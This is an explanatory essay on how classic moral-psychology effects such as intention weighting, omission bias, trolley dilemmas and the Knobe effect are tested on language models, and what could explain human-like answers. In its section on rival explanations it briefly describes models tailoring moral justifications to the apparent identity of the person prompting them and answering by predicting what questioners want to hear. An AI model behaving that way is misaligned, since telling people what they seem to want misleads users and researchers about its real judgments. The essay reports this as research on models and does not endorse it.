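# What human-like moral judgments in language models reveal about how the models work

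## Which human moral effects are tested on language models, and how?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies train them further into assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Moral psychologists have spent decades studying what influences ordinary people's moral judgments, mainly by asking participants to read and judge short written cases called vignettes. Because vignettes are text, researchers can give the same ones to language models, and many have done so since about 2023.

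Language models often answer moral questions much as people do. They condemn intended harm more than accidental harm, prefer harmful inaction to harmful action, and call bad side effects more intentional than good ones. Researchers disagree about what this resemblance reveals. The models might judge cases in something like the human way, repeat a pattern from human writing, give the kind of answer that their later training rewarded, or react to superficial features of the test. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the human experiments found and exactly what researchers measure when they run one on a model.

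### The effects in people

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) tested how an agent's desire, the agent's belief and the outcome affect people's moral judgments. In one story, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether it burns. In one version, Jenny wants and expects to burn the hand, but her partner happens to let go. In another, she burns it by accident. Cushman wrote eight stories like this and showed them to online volunteers. One group of 160 rated how wrong the behaviour was, on a seven-point scale, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. Belief accounted for 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings, desire for 21% and the outcome for 3%. For blame,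 belief accounted for 50%, desire for 13% and the outcome for 22%.

Intention weighting means judging a harm by what the agent meant or believed as well as by what happened. How much the outcome counts depends on whether people are asked about blame, punishment or wrongness. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe later work that traced the effect of outcomes on blame and punishment to two sources. Observers infer more carelessness when the harm is severe, and they impose stiffer penalties even after researchers control for that inference. A model's blame ratings could therefore look far too sensitive to outcomes when compared with human wrongness ratings, even if they are typical of human blame ratings.

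The trolley cases come from moral philosophy. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) tested four of them on about 5,000 visitors to a website. In one, Denise is on a runaway train that will hit five people unless she turns it onto a side track, where it will hit one. Of those who judged her case first, 89% said she may turn it. In another, Frank is on a footbridge and can save the five by shoving a heavy man in front of the train, and only 11% said he may. These two cases differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim, creates a new threat and uses the man's death as the means of saving the five, whereas Denise redirects an existing threat and the death is a side effect. The study therefore included a more closely matched pair, in which Ned and Oscar both throw a switch. Hitting the one person is the means of saving the five in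 Ned's case and a foreseen side effect in Oscar's. Approval was 56% for Ned and 72% for Oscar, so the distinction between means and side effect does matter to people, but the gap was 16 points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank.

Approval levels vary between studies much more than the order of the cases does. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people about a switch case like Denise's, a footbridge case like Frank's, and a "loop" case in which the diverted trolley stops only because it hits someone. Average support for the sacrifice was 81% for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge, and every country showed the same order. The 51% is far above the 11% for Frank's case, but the samples differed (Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated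 men), and their question was what the man should do, not whether the act was permissible. A model that endorses the push half the time would therefore match people well on one of these datasets and badly on the other, while a model that reversed the order would match neither.

People also judge harm by action to be worse than harm by inaction. For example, most people judge giving a terminally ill patient a lethal injection to be worse than deliberately withholding life-prolonging treatment from the same patient (Cushman and Young, 2011). The classic experiment is in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In its story, John has reached the final of a club tennis tournament against the star Ivan Lendl, and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the restaurant's house dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In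 another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Of the 57 students who rated John's morality in each ending, 37 (65%) rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and one rated it as worse.

Recommending the dressing might suggest a stronger will to do harm than staying silent, so Spranca and colleagues ran a version in which John is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation more immoral and none judged the silence more immoral. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the original tennis story with 313 people who each saw only one ending. Across that story and a second one, participants rated the action 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than the inaction. They also rated the action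 as more intentional, so this design did not hold perceived intention equal.

Omission bias covers both judging harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action and choosing inaction over an action that is no more harmful. Choices are harder to interpret than judgments, because someone who chooses inaction may simply prefer its outcome. Spranca and colleagues addressed this by swapping the outcomes between two versions of a case. In one version of a medical case, an infection carries a 20% risk of brain damage and the procedure that prevents it carries a 15% risk. In the other, the risks are reversed. Cases like these are paired frames, because both versions offer the same two outcomes but inaction leads to a different one in each. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who imagined themselves as the physician gave the 15% risk an average of 62.9 when it came from inaction and 53.4 when it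 came from treatment. They gave the 20% risk −38.0 when it came from inaction and −51.5 when it came from treatment. Comparing the two versions shows that people rated each outcome higher when it came from inaction, which neither version could show alone.

Some people will even accept more harm to avoid acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an earlier experiment about a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents the flu but can also kill. Most participants would not vaccinate their child unless the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. On average, these participants would accept at most about 5 deaths in 10,000, half the risk of the disease.

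The last effect differs from the others because the question does not look like a moral one. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead with the predicted result. Of those who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and 77% of those who read it said that he did not help the environment intentionally.

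This is the side-effect asymmetry, also known as the Knobe effect. Whether the result is good or bad seems to affect whether people call it intentional, even though the chairman's state of mind looks identical in the two stories. This conflicts with the common-sense view that people first settle what someone intended and then decide how to judge it. Knobe linked the effect to another asymmetry. Across this story and a military one, people gave the agent 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about the cause, but there is little doubt that the effect exists. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a large multi-laboratory project found an even bigger difference than the original study did. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder,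 2026) found that, in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% declined to call the help intentional.

### Why psychologists care about such small changes

These studies are useful because the researcher changes one feature of a case, leaves the rest alone, and sees whether the judgment changes. If it does, the process behind the judgment must be sensitive to that feature in some way. Hauser and colleagues compare artificial dilemmas to the black-and-white gratings that vision scientists show people. Neither appears in daily life, but both let an experimenter vary one dimension at a time. Invented cases also keep out personal attachments and loyalties to real groups.

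The method matters all the more because people are bad at reporting their own reasons. Most of Hauser and colleagues' participants could not give a justification that accounted for their pattern of answers, so the pattern was better evidence than the explanation. The Ned and Oscar cases show that people respond to something that separates a means from a side effect, but the percentages don't show how people represent it or whether emotion plays a part.

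Researchers began applying this logic to language models around 2023. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) use the term "machine psychology" for studying models with the kinds of behavioural experiments psychologists run on people. Their paper, *Machine Psychology*, first circulated in March 2023. In one of the first examples, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, decision problems from the human literature and found some of the same biases. Unlike a benchmark, which scores how well a model performs, an experiment in machine psychology starts from the hypothesis that a model should answer one way if it has some representation or ability, and another way if it doesn't. These experiments are also practical because outsiders can run them on commercial models whose inner workings the companies keep private.

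Several warnings from Hagendorff and colleagues apply directly to moral vignettes. A human-like answer is evidence for a human-like ability only if good controls rule out other ways of producing it. Failing to give that answer does not prove that the ability is missing, since people also make mistakes on tasks they can do. They distrust self-reports from models, as they do from people. They also note that by 2024 several human-like biases had largely disappeared from newer models, perhaps because those models reasoned better and perhaps because the test items had leaked into their training data. Each finding therefore describes particular models from a particular date.

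In an early study of moral judgment in language models, *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) transcribed 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story from people. Experts marked which factors each story contained, such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The researchers could then estimate how much each factor shifted the answer on average, for people and for each model. An overall agreement score would not show this, because a model can agree with people on many stories and still weigh the factors differently.

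### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous number of passages, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has no special tendency to answer questions. Given the chairman story and a question, it may well continue with a second question, as an exam paper would. Researchers therefore usually set up the text so that a short answer is the natural continuation.

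Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model first on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then on which of its responses are preferred by people or by other models standing in for them. Many papers call all of this fine-tuning. It can change a model's moral answers as well as its style. Nie and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the answers of the one with preference training agreed with people's on 20.2% of the moral stories, against 32.3% for the one trained on instructions alone, though the margins of error overlap. When a developer has released both a base model and its post-trained version, comparing them is the obvious way to find out which stage a moral effect comes from.

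Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before the final answer. The answer then depends on that text as well as on the vignette, so a result found with reasoning on may not hold with it off, and vice versa.

### Turning answers into numbers

The most direct method is to measure the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token after the vignette and question, instead of having it write an answer. Suppose these are 0.30 and 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 for yes and 0.25 for no. Nie and colleagues used this method where they could, and counted anything between 40% and 60% as ambiguous. Many commercial chat services do not expose the probabilities, so for these they had to ask for a label, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results.

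The alternative is to have the model answer many times and count the answers. Each time, the program draws a token at random, using the model's probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature. The probability of drawing a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for that token and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower values exaggerate the differences, so odds of 3 to 1 for "Yes" become 9 to 1 at T = 0.5, and near zero the program picks "Yes" every time. Near zero, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 51% therefore produces the same unanimous answers as one that gives it nearly 100%, so a report that a model "always" condemns an act is hard to interpret unless it gives the temperature.

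The form of the question also affects what a test can detect. A rating scale, like Cushman's seven points, can register a difference of degree between two acts that the model would call wrong. A forced choice between two actions can't register that difference, but it prevents the model from choosing the middle of the scale. Models also react to features that should be irrelevant, such as which option comes first. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, control for this by varying how each case is presented. In one case, a gang has taken hostages, and the model must choose between killing the gang's leader and refusing to. They asked 22 post-trained models each such question in three wordings, with the options in both orders, ten times each, at temperature 1 and with reasoning switched off. Each model therefore gave 60 answers per case, each in a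 fresh session so that no answer could influence the next. Averaging over the wordings and orders gives an estimate of how likely the model is to break the moral rule. Repeating the procedure on a slightly changed case shows how much the change affects that likelihood.

### Why 300 samples are not 300 participants

Asking one model the same question 300 times estimates something different from asking 300 people once. The people have different upbringings and convictions, and if the researcher recruited them well, their answers support a conclusion about the population they came from. Three hundred samples from one model, with one prompt and fixed settings, are repeated draws from a single probability distribution. If the true probability of "Yes" is 0.8, the standard error after 300 draws is about 2.3 percentage points, but that precision applies only to this model's response to this exact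 wording. Where the service exposes token probabilities, the researcher can read the probability of "Yes" directly from a single query.

Significance tests are easy to misread here, because with enough draws almost any difference between two vignettes becomes statistically significant, even one that a change of punctuation would remove. Adding vignettes, wordings and models helps with this problem, but adding draws does not. Cushman had a similar problem with human participants and used the average judgment of each scenario as the unit of analysis, to check that the effects held across stories and not just in one.

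Differences between people are also informative. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the strength of the Knobe effect varies with gender, migration background and whether someone holds a managerial position, and they conclude that there is almost certainly no single explanation for everyone. The 18% of Knobe's participants who declined to call the harm intentional may understand the case differently from the rest, whereas a model that says "No" in 18% of draws is one system producing both answers by chance. Some researchers try to create variety by telling the model to answer as various invented people. When Nie and colleagues did this with one version of GPT-3.5, the personas agreed with people on an average of 28.9% of the moral stories, no better than the 32.3% without any persona.

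### Looking inside

Besides testing a model's behaviour, a researcher who has the model's files can observe and alter its computation. A model processes text through a series of layers, and after each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. This vector, called the token's hidden state or the residual stream, carries what the model has computed so far that later layers might use. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two versions of a case, such as the chairman who harms and the chairman who helps, copies the hidden state at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the answer about the helpful chairman moves towards "intentional", the copied vector contains something that the answer depends on. Repeating this over many layers and tokens shows where the difference between the two cases affects the answer.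 In steering, the researcher shifts the hidden states in a chosen direction while the model reads a new case. To find the direction, the researcher might average the hidden states over many cases that have some feature and subtract the average over cases that lack it, then add the resulting vector at a chosen strength. Sauter and Schirmer used steering to make a model's judgments more or less sensitive to changes in the context. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the answer, though the model may not normally rely on it when judging a case.

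## What could explain a model that answers like a person?

Suppose an assistant calls the chairman's harm to the environment intentional but not his help, as most of Knobe's participants did, and its answers stay steady across wordings and samples. Many evaluations stop at about that point. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. At least four different things could produce such a match, and they lead to different expectations about how the assistant will answer the next case.

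### Four readings

The shared-processing reading holds that the model computes the judgment in a way relevantly similar to how people do. For example, the model would have a counterpart of whatever makes a bad side effect seem more intentional to people than a good one. How similar the two must be depends on the level of description, and no one expects a match at the level of neurons. If this reading is right, the model should respond to and ignore the same features as people, even in newly written stories.

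The model may show the effect because it absorbed the pattern from human text. In the narrowest version of this explanation, called contamination, the training data contain Knobe's story or his published results. In a broader version, the model can learn the pattern without seeing the experiment. If people who write about accidents and company scandals use "intentionally" more readily for bad results than for good ones, a model that learns to predict their words will learn to do the same. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that decoded broad categories of moral concern from models' hidden states, which suggests that models can form moral abstractions without explicit moral training.

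The asymmetry could instead come from post-training. Raters who compare two draft answers may prefer the one that holds a polluting executive responsible, and a model trained on many such preferences may end up calling the chairman's act intentional as part of condemning him. This could happen without any developer planning it. If this explanation is right, the base model should show little or no asymmetry.

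On the demand reading, a model's answer depends on cues about what the test's designers or the questioner want. Psychologists have long had the same worry about human participants, who may guess what an experiment is about and oblige the experimenter. One example in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* is "moral mimicry", in which models fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May, Google DeepMind researchers and others, who want test questions that a model can't answer well just by predicting what we want to hear.

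These explanations can all be true, partly because they answer different questions. Absorbed text and post-training concern where an effect came from, while shared processing concerns how the model computes it now. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offer one way to combine them. They propose that a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a moral habit could come from human text but reach users only because post-training favoured a character who has it.

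As a hypothetical example, suppose the gap between harm and help is 10 percentage points in the base model and 40 in the assistant, and the assistant's gap falls to 25 when the question no longer looks like a psychology test. Pretraining text, post-training and demand effects would all seem to contribute, so it would make more sense to ask how much each adds than which one is correct.

### Tests on which the readings disagree

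In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) calls it a fallacy to conclude from a close match that models and people share a mechanism. Lin argues that a match is necessary for equivalence but not sufficient, because different mechanisms can produce the same output, as digital and mechanical clocks do. "Necessary" seems slightly too strong for any single experiment, since a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it.

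Researchers therefore need tests where the readings predict different results. The table gives rough predictions for an effect that a post-trained assistant has already shown.

| Test | Shared processing | Absorbed text | Post-training | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar version of the case | Effect persists, and varies in size as it does in people | Effect fades as the case becomes less like familiar text | Effect persists wherever the rewarded kind of answer fits | Effect persists only if the cues do |
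| Base model compared with its post-trained version | Probably in both, if the base model can handle the question | In both | Absent or much weaker in the base model | Probably stronger after post-training, which rewards pleasing people |
| New wording, same meaning | Little change | Changes if the new words usually accompany different judgments | Little change, unless the new words no longer trigger the habit | Changes if the new words add or remove cues |
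| New meaning, nearly the same wording | Judgment changes as people's does | Judgment stays close to that of the familiar case | Judgment changes only if training rewarded a different answer for such cases | Judgment stays the same while the cues do |
| Intervention inside the model | Altering how the model represents the agent or outcome changes judgments across many stories | Altering activity tied to particular words or familiar stories matters most | Restoring the base model's activity removes the effect | Altering how the model represents the test or questioner removes the effect |

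Lin's standard is that a model's output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same otherwise. A model could meet the first half by reacting to every change, or the second by reacting to none, so the two tests of wording belong together. Some relevant changes are tiny. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), replacing stray cats with rats in a story about setting traps turned people's disapproval into approval. UAB Reporter's example of an irrelevant change is the day of the week, since a lie is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. The *Nature* paper also describes a case where models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. That would count against the shared-processing reading, unless people's answers shift with the format too.

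Testing a model on unfamiliar cases is a good way to detect whether it is repeating a published experiment. It is less good at showing whether the model processes cases as people do or has learned from text how people generally use "intentionally", because that learned pattern will also apply to new stories. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need a story in which people's judgments differ from what the usual verbal pattern predicts.

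Examining a model's internal activity can help explain its answers, but only if the researcher changes that activity. Lin warns that a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, may pick up information that the model never uses. Copying activity between two versions of a case avoids this problem because it tests whether the activity affects the answer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in an experiment where rival explanations predict different results. The design matters as much as the technique because every explanation implies that some internal activity affects the answer, so finding such an effect does not by itself favor one of them.

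### How much a result should count

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the difference between a match and a more discriminating test. Suppose each of the four readings names a different main source of the human-like effect, so that only one can be true, and each starts with a probability of 25%. Suppose also that the effect has a 0.9 probability of appearing in the assistant if the main source is shared processing, absorbed text or post-training, and a 0.8 probability if it is demand. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each reading's starting probability by the probability of the effect under that reading, then divide by the total. The products are 0.225 for each of the first three readings and 0.200 for demand, for a total of 0.875. The updated probabilities are therefore about 26% for each of the first three and 23% for demand.

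So the match barely changes how likely each explanation is. More matches of the same kind would be further evidence against demand, but the other three explanations would remain equally likely however many the researcher collected.

Suppose the researcher tests the base model and finds no effect. That result would be likely if post-training produced the effect, but unlikely if the model absorbed it from its pretraining text.

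| Reading | After the match | Probability of no effect in the base model | After finding no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared processing | 26% | 0.3 | 19% |
| Absorbed text | 26% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Post-training | 26% | 0.8 | 51% |
| Demand | 23% | 0.4 | 23% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) Post-training and absorbed text started out equally probable, and this one result made post-training eight times as probable as absorbed text. If the base model had shown the effect, that would mainly have counted against post-training, which would have dropped to about 9%, while shared processing and absorbed text would have stood at about 30% and 39%. Testing a base model is therefore a good way to find out about post-training, but it does little to distinguish shared processing from absorbed text.

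The conclusion depends on the probabilities used, and there is some reason to doubt the 0.1. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as framing effects, which are not specifically moral. One measure, scored from −1 to 1, was the tendency to judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. Instruction training moved the T5 model's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and the OLMo model's from 0.04 to −0.32. Someone who compared only the scores before and after would conclude that instruction training had created both biases.

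Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the instruction data, training each base model on the examples meant for the other. If the biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if they came from pretraining (the earlier stage of learning to predict text), models built on the same base should. Across the 32 biases, the models grouped better by base than by instruction data. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so neither grouping was tight. The two base models also differ in architecture, so the effect of the base may not come only from the pretraining text.

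Even so, Itzhak and colleagues plausibly explain biases that don't show in a base model by suggesting that pretraining may create a tendency that instruction training brings out. Someone who takes that seriously might raise the 0.1 for absorbed text to 0.4. That would raise the final probability of absorbed text from 6% to about 22% and lower that of post-training from 51% to 43%. Post-training would still rank first, but with much less confidence.

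### Does predicting people's judgments require judging as they do?

A more basic objection to this scheme is that absorbed text and shared processing may not be competing explanations. Human writing contains many stories in which people do harm and others blame or excuse them. To predict who will be blamed in a new story, a model may have to learn the process people use to assign blame. In that case, the model would come to share the process by absorbing the text.

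Marks and colleagues make the general version of this argument with a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this continuation requires modelling what both characters believe, intend and desire.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) had made a similar argument, with a toy example. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each by one of three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets. He trained a small language model on the documents without labeling the authors. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas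 set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, the model produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. The model had learned to represent beliefs by learning to predict text, and this representation affected what it wrote. Andreas adds that this doesn't make language models human-like in any general sense.

A model can predict well through a process quite unlike the one that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation they accounted for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples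 of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a similar model could succeed in either of two ways, depending on how many past positions it was given. With only the two latest positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), as if it were fitting a curve and extending it, and it predicted better. These figures come from probes, so Lin's warning applies, but they fit the idea that models can learn the same prediction task through two different processes.

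The objection keeps some force because orbits are much simpler than human writing, and shortcuts that work for planets might fail on the variety of situations in which people blame each other. But language models also have advantages over people that could lead them to use a different process. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that they now predict the next word much more accurately than people do, and that they better remember both what they read in training and the text so far. A person can also predict a judgment without sharing it. A psychologist who is not inclined to call the chairman's harm intentional can still predict that about four in five participants will.

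Similar doubts apply even to models trained directly on human choices. The best known is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on more than 10 million decisions from over 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a shortcut that such a model might take. If a participant's earlier choices carry all the available information about the next one, the model can predict well without using the instructions, the stimuli or the feedback. In a moral experiment, it could predict that a participant will judge a tenth story "wrong" because they judged the first nine "wrong", without using the tenth story.

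Still, a model that learns to predict people can come to work more like them. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short cognitive tasks to 97 people and three AI agents. On 13 tasks the agents' scores matched people's, and a classifier given only the scores could barely tell the two apart (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With measures of how they had done the tasks, such as whether they switched choices after a loss, it reached 0.88. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells human verification and so has an interest in finding such differences. But on the three tasks where they could also test Centaur, a model trained on human choices, it was closer to people than the agents were, though it still differed from them. Its process measures were 0.44 standard deviations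 from people's on average, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the agents.

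## Do models weigh intentions as people do?

Papers on language models use "intention" for at least three different things: what the agent wanted to happen, what the agent believed would happen, and whether the harm was a means to the agent's goal or only a side effect. These can differ within a single case. In Cushman's welding story, Jenny can want to burn her partner's hand while believing that the metal won't carry the heat. Knobe's chairman believes that his programme will harm the environment but has no particular wish to harm it. Oscar foresees that throwing the switch will kill one person, but unlike Ned he doesn't need that death to save the five.

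The distinction matters because people weigh the three differently. In Cushman's data, belief accounted for about three times as much of the variation in wrongness ratings as desire did. A model that condemned Jenny mainly for her desires would therefore be weighing intentions differently from the way people do.

### Accidents and failed attempts

When someone intends harm and causes it, a harsh judgment could be due to either the intention or the outcome. Accidents and failed attempts separate the two, because only one of them is bad. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* gives a real example of an accident. In 2010 the singer Randy Blythe threw a fan off the stage at a concert in the Czech Republic, expecting the crowd to catch him. The fan landed on his head and died weeks later. People who judge by intention will be more lenient with Blythe than with someone who attempts murder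 and fails, while people who judge by outcome will be harsher on Blythe.

Psychologists usually add a case in which someone intends harm and causes it, and a case in which they do neither, for four cases in total. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* used this design and found that both intention (η² = 0.76) and outcome (η² = 0.65) had large effects on judgments of permissibility. These effect sizes can add up to more than 1.

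A hypothetical example shows why all four cases are needed. Suppose people and a model rate wrongness from 1 to 7.

| Case | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No harm intended or caused | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental harm | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Failed attempt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Intended harm that succeeds | 7 | 7 |

People's ratings and the model's both average 4 and correlate at 0.6, so a paper that reported only those figures could call the model fairly human-like. The weight of intention is the average rating where the agent intended harm minus the average where the agent didn't. For people, that is 6.25 − 1.75 = 4.5, and the same calculation for outcome gives 1.5. For the model, the weights are reversed, with 1.5 for intention and 4.5 for outcome. The model judges mainly by outcome, which neither the average nor the correlation shows.

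People infer more carelessness from a worse outcome, as Nobes et al. (2023) also found. A good accident vignette therefore has to make clear that the agent's mistaken belief was reasonable. Otherwise, what looks like sensitivity to outcome may really reflect what the reader thinks the agent should have known.

Early assistants seem to have leaned heavily on outcomes. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave four of them stories in which the agent's conduct was the same and the result was either neutral or bad. The models, like the participants in the original experiment, first estimated the risk, then learned the outcome and made six judgments, including negligence, blame and punishment. The outcome shifted people's judgments by at most 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 the shifts ran from 1.43 to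 5.97. (Gemini Pro changed only its probability estimates, but it gave just 28 valid answers.)

Those figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the models' answers varied about half as much as people's and an effect measured in standard deviations grows as variation shrinks. On average that would nearly double the models' figures, but it is not enough to explain the largest of them.

The result also depended on the design, so a single number can't describe how much outcomes affect a model's judgments. When each participant saw both outcomes side by side, the effect on people's judgments became small for everything except blame and punishment. In this design, GPT-4 showed no significant difference in its ratings of risk, recklessness or negligence, though it still assigned more blame and punishment to the unlucky agent. The effect on Claude 2.1's blame ratings rose from 4.47 to 6.37.

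### Estimating weights from published stories

Nie and colleagues were early to apply this sort of analysis to models on a large scale. They transcribed 206 stories from 24 papers, 62 about morality and 144 about causation. In one of the causation stories, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused the break, although it took the weight of both children.

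Their measure is the average marginal component effect, which works like the subtraction above. For each factor, they took the average probability of "yes" across stories with one attribute and subtracted the average across stories with the opposite attribute:

Δ = mean P(yes | harm inevitable) − mean P(yes | harm avoidable)

If a model's average probability of calling the act permissible is 0.6 when the harm is inevitable and 0.4 when it is avoidable, its Δ is 0.2. A Δ of zero means the factor made no difference on average.

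The weights differed a good deal between models that looked alike on other measures. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude were much more likely than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less likely to permit harm by personal force, such as pushing someone. People are also generally more likely to permit harm as a side effect than harm as a means, but no model clearly showed this pattern.

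The overall agreement score was also easy to change. Adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist" to the prompt raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement with people on the moral stories by 8.1 percentage points. This probably did not make the model's reasoning more human, since most people are not strict consequentialists. In a separate test, the same model labelled the moral factors in stories with 70.9% accuracy after seeing some examples. So a model may recognise a factor without giving it the weight that people do.

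The stories came from different experiments, though, and factors can occur together in them, as means and personal force do in the footbridge case. A simple difference between averages for one factor therefore includes the effects of any others that tend to occur with it. The finding about means and side effects would be more convincing if it came from stories that differed only in that respect.

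### Dilemmas built from a causal template

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, produced many such stories from a diagram of causes and effects in which three things can vary. The first is whether the harm is a means, lying on the path from the action to the good result, or a side effect that branches off from that path. The second is whether an outside cause would bring about the harm anyway, making it inevitable. The third is whether the agent performs the harmful action or fails to stop somebody else from performing it.

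GPT-4 then filled in the details (a person, an opportunity, a harm, a benefit, an outside cause), and a program combined them into stories. Each scenario varies three features with two options each, which gives eight versions, so 50 scenarios yielded 400 test items. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers generated them in separate requests and supervised that stage by hand.

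In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would leave residents without it for a while. In the avoidable version, the residents keep their park if she does nothing. In the inevitable version, they lose it whatever she does, because the city has ordered construction. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't prevent it.

A first group of 80 people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, to check that mild harms came with mild benefits. A second group of 100 judged the versions of ten scenarios. These versions had only mild harms, because severe harms can mask the effects of other factors. The second group rated whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. GPT-4 answered each item 20 times and Claude 2.1 five times, both at temperature 1. The table gives the estimated differences for people, with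 95% intervals.

| Contrast | Permissibility, people | Intention, people | GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | Same direction as people on both questions |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | Same direction as people on both questions |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) | No clear effect on permissibility |

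GPT-4 therefore followed the contrasts for means and avoidability, but whether harm came from action or omission had no effect on its permissibility ratings. Fränken and colleagues describe people as showing no credible effect of omission either, but their interval for permissibility excludes zero. People found harmful action slightly *more* permissible than harmful omission, which is the opposite of the expected direction.

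I would not read much into GPT-4's null result, because the scenario is an unusual test of omission. Noor doesn't stop a colleague, which readers may see as quite different from letting nature take its course. In more standard cases, models can prefer inaction even more strongly than people do.

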